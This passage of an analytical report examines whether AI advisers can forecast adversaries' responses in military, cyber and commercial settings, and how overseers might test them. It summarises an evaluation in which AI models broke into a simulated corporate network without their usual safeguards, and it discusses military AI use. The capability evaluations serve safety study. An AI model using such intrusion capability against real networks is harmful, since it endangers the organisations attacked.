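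There is better evidence that models expect an adversary that has shown restraint to keep showing it, as Claude did on the last turn of Payne's race for minerals. But Payne gives too few examples to show how common this error is.

A model that considers only the adversary's first reply can recommend the wrong move even when it forecasts that reply correctly. Suppose a move gains the client 10 if the adversary holds back and loses 30 if it retaliates. With a 20 per cent chance of retaliation, the move appears to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or +2. But suppose that when the adversary holds back, its ally imposes sanctions that reduce the client's gain to 5. The move is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30, or −2. The evidence that models neglect later replies comes mainly from four-in-a-row, where Chen and colleagues could best predict a model's moves from the immediate value of each move. Applying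 that result to a diplomatic crisis is an argument by analogy, and newer models may look further ahead.

Two sides are also more likely to make the same error at once if they consult similar models. Suppose a model badly underestimates the risk of retaliation in 20 per cent of crises. If each side uses a model with this error rate and the models' errors are independent, both will err in 4 per cent of crises. If they use the same model, both could err in as many as 20 per cent. When both err, each side would push forward, expecting the other to give way.

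But using the same model could also help, because either side could ask it what it would advise the other to do. In Payne's nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude's game against itself included several nuclear strikes. One game per model is too few to show whether shared models make crises safer or more dangerous, so this point also rests on argument.

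### Military planning

AI that helps a human choose is called *decision support*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that most military decision-support systems are still in development, but that armed forces have begun to use some. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets. Before 2026, the 18th Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken a cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

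A system can be excellent at identifying targets and still offer no help in forecasting what the enemy will do after losing one. Speed may still affect forecasting, since a commander who decides in minutes has less time to consider the enemy's response.

General-purpose language models are also entering military work. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, and that xAI has agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that relies on AI to analyse incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command and communications. None of this shows that a model has forecast an adversary's response for a real commander, or that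 a bad forecast has caused a real failure.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) treats forecasting as a future use of language models. For example, it suggests that US European Command could give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. To answer well, the model would have to estimate how each option affects both Russia's fear of punishment if it attacks and its fear of an American strike if it doesn't.

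### Cyber defence

Official use is easier to document in cyber defence. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a programme that tests advanced models in defending government systems. The government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates such models, spent two weeks using several of them to look for configuration errors in a test copy of its research platform. The models found several real problems, which staff then fixed.

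Finding a configuration error takes little forecasting, because the error is there regardless of what an attacker plans to do. Forecasting matters more once an intruder is inside the network. Suppose that cutting off an infected machine gains the defender 10 points if the intruder doesn't notice, but loses 30 if the intruder responds by wiping data elsewhere. A defender that assumes the intruder will carry on as before will cut off the machine too early.

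A striking recent result in cyber attack is a poor guide to whether models anticipate an adversary's responses. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. The models also worked without their usual safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended.

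The models showed great technical skill, getting past defences that nobody had weakened on purpose. But no person was there to notice an intrusion and change the defences, so the models did not need to predict how a defender would respond. The AI Security Institute noted a similar limit in its earlier tests, which also did not penalise a model for actions that would set off security alerts. Against a real security team, a search that sets off alerts could gain useful information but also lead the team to cut off the attacker's access.

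Real attackers may not need much foresight yet. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An attacker who exploits a known weakness can succeed without predicting how the defender would respond. An official at the same agency said that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

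### Negotiation and trading

The evidence of use in commerce is less specific. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) notes that people ask language models for advice about financial decisions, job searches and legal matters. Some of these questions involve another party who will respond. A job applicant who asks whether to demand a higher salary needs to know how likely the employer is to agree, refuse or withdraw the offer. The overall share of offers that employers withdraw doesn't help answer this, because most applicants don't make aggressive demands.

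Errors about the other party can badly hurt an agent's results. In *EpiAgent*'s bargaining experiments, a trained buyer scored close to zero when it acted on random beliefs about the seller. Both the buyer and the seller were small models, so the size of the loss may differ in real negotiations.

Traders face a similar problem when they test a strategy on past prices. Those prices don't include any reaction to the strategy's orders, so the test in effect assumes that other traders won't respond to them. That is reasonable for a small order, but a large one can move the price and reveal the trader's intentions, and competitors may then trade against it.

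### Do people catch the bad advice?

Human oversight helps only if people can tell good advice from bad. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice *automation bias*. This bias varies with the task, the design of the system and who is accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on this with future military officers. In 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

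In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice rounds. Military training could explain the gap, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took part three years later, which could explain it too.

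People may be more vulnerable to wrong advice than these percentages suggest, because the figures seem to include trials in which the participant had already given the same wrong answer as the AI and so could not switch to it. The same problem affects another result. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials with AI advice. But they counted advice as followed only when it made someone switch, and the number of trials suggests that the rejections include people who had agreed with the AI from the start.

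The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Switching more often is sensible if the testing covered the task at hand. But people could place the same trust in a model's forecasts of an enemy government because it has an excellent record in recognising aircraft, even if it has no record in forecasting what governments do.

Forecasts of an adversary's behaviour are harder to check than pictures of aircraft, and a persuasive explanation may lead people to rely on them too much. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone, but increased it in some other cases.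 Nobody can look up whether a rival government will retaliate next week, so an explanation of why it won't would probably increase over-reliance.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* comes closer to strategic advice. In its experiment, 1,500 people discussed decisions with an AI before making their final choice. How the conversations shifted people's choices did not differ significantly between strategic and non-strategic tasks. This gives no sign that people become more careful when another player is involved, but it doesn't show whether the advice was good.

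### Asking for conditional forecasts

A buyer or overseer can test an adviser's foresight by asking it, before anyone acts, for the probability of each important response to each option. They can then compare these probabilities with what happens, for example by squared error. A forecast of 0.4 for retaliation has a squared error of 0.36 if the adversary retaliates and 0.16 if it doesn't.

The overseer has to score the months in which the client moved separately from the months in which it didn't. The table does this for the 60-month example, in which the adversary retaliated after six of the client's 15 moves and never struck otherwise.

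| Forecast of a strike | Average error, all 60 months | Average error, the 15 months with a move |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 40% after a move, otherwise 0% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The adviser that always forecasts 10 per cent looks excellent over the whole period, but in the months that matter for the decision it does worse than one that always forecasts 50 per cent.

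Using comparisons with simple rules like these, Xie and colleagues found that training had improved a model's play but left its forecasts worse than a constant guess. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) shows that testers can collect probabilities throughout a game, by having the model state with every move how likely each enemy piece was to be the hidden "Regent". Those probabilities concerned a fact about the game, whereas a test of an adviser should ask how the adversary will respond.

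Asking a model for a forecast is easy, but it can change the behaviour under test. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 did better in one role when it had to write a forecast before moving. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, did worse with a forecast against an opponent playing win-stay, lose-shift, by 27 points a match as seeker and 32 as hider. The Qwen comparison used older runs that also differed in other ways, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Testers should run the adviser both with and without the request for a forecast.

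With real events, the overseer also sees only the adversary's response to the option the client chose. If the client moves only when the adviser considers it safe, the record will contain few dangerous cases. A simulation avoids this problem by starting from the same position twice, once with the move and once without, but its results are only as good as the simulated adversary.

### Opponents that adapt

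An adviser that does well against a predictable opponent may fail against one that learns. Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning, then had it play against three kinds of opponent. Each match had 50 rounds, so the highest possible score was 50.

| Opponent | Score as seeker | Score as hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Program that models how the player learns | +1.0 | +0.5 |
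| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

A buyer who saw only the first row would badly overrate the model.

In cyber security, this means testing attackers and defenders against each other. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes cyber ranges in which one AI attacks while another defends. The company has an interest in promoting its own work, but it is right that a test can't measure how well an attacker anticipates a defender's responses unless there is a defender that responds.

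The main drawback of an adaptive opponent is that it makes results harder to compare. If one adviser scores lower than another, it may have forecast worse, or its opponent may have adapted better. *Confident at the moment of action* used a fixed opponent for this reason. Testers could use a fixed opponent to compare advisers and an adaptive one to find their weaknesses.

Building a realistic test can also take far longer than running it. The AI Security Institute took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Adding a human security team would make every run more expensive, because people would have to be on duty throughout.

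### Deadlines and repeated runs

Changing the deadline tests whether an adviser assumes that an adversary who has held back so far will keep doing so. The tester varies only how much time remains in the scenario and asks the adviser for the chance of retaliation each time. If the adversary stands to lose everything on the final turn, a forecast that is the same with 20 turns left as on the last turn is suspect. Payne's nuclear crises are the main reason to run this test, though they did not separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios.

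An adversary that is winning may prefer to wait even when a deadline is near, so the test should include cases where a deadline does not make escalation more likely. Otherwise an adviser could pass by learning to predict an attack whenever time is short.

Asking each question several times shows how much the advice depends on chance, as it often did in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Running a simulation many times also makes its estimates more precise. If a simulated adversary retaliates in 40 of 100 runs, its true retaliation rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent, which is above the break-even point of 25 per cent.

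Testing two options under three deadlines, with 100 runs each, takes 600 runs. That is manageable for short written scenarios, since Jensen and colleagues collected far more responses, but 600 runs at Zero Energy's median price would cost about $100,000.

Running a simulation more times can't correct a mistaken picture of the adversary. If the simulated adversary is too timid, a thousand runs will give an estimate that is precise but wrong. Keay, who ran hundreds of simulated wars for his article in RUSI, argues that such simulations should map possible paths to escalation instead of predicting which one will occur. Even a rare result is then useful if it reveals a response that planners had not considered.

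### A second team on the adversary's side

A second team can look for responses that the adviser missed. It should receive the facts as the adversary would see them, without the adviser's recommendation, and write down how it would respond to each option in the adversary's place. The client can then compare the two sets of forecasts and find out why they differ.

The evidence for this safeguard is mostly indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Deciding first does not remove the problem, though, because participants in Kahn and colleagues' experiment also answered before they saw the advice, and some still switched to wrong answers. There is also some evidence from games, where Shen and colleagues made strategies harder to exploit by giving each side its own agent.

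The simulated players in Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan game rarely disagreed, which suggests that a second copy of the same model may make a poor second team. A different model or people who know the adversary well could help. Such people are scarce, and a crisis may not leave enough time for their work, so a second team would be most useful before a crisis begins.

### Human advisers also misjudge adversaries

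An adviser that fails some of these tests may still be better than the person it would replace. Human leaders also misperceive their adversaries, as Jervis's book describes, and Keay blames many strategic catastrophes on overconfidence in simple models of how a war will unfold. People can also make mistakes by rejecting correct information from a machine. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

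People don't necessarily treat human advice more critically than AI advice. In the aircraft experiment, members of the public changed 12.1 per cent of their answers after AI advice and 11.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst. Cadets changed 6.5 and 6.1 per cent, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The fair test is therefore to give human experts the same cases, information and deadlines, and score their conditional forecasts the same way. Results from games don't settle whether experts or models would do better. GPT-5 outscored people at rock-paper-scissors against programs that modelled the player, but people did better than language models in Dagaev and colleagues' campaign game. Experts' time makes this the most expensive of the tests, though a modest number of cases could reveal a large difference.

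An overseer should include the simple rules in this comparison too. Suppose experts scored 0.30 in the months after a move and the model scored 0.27. Replacing the experts with the model would improve the forecasts, but both would still do worse than always guessing 50 per cent.
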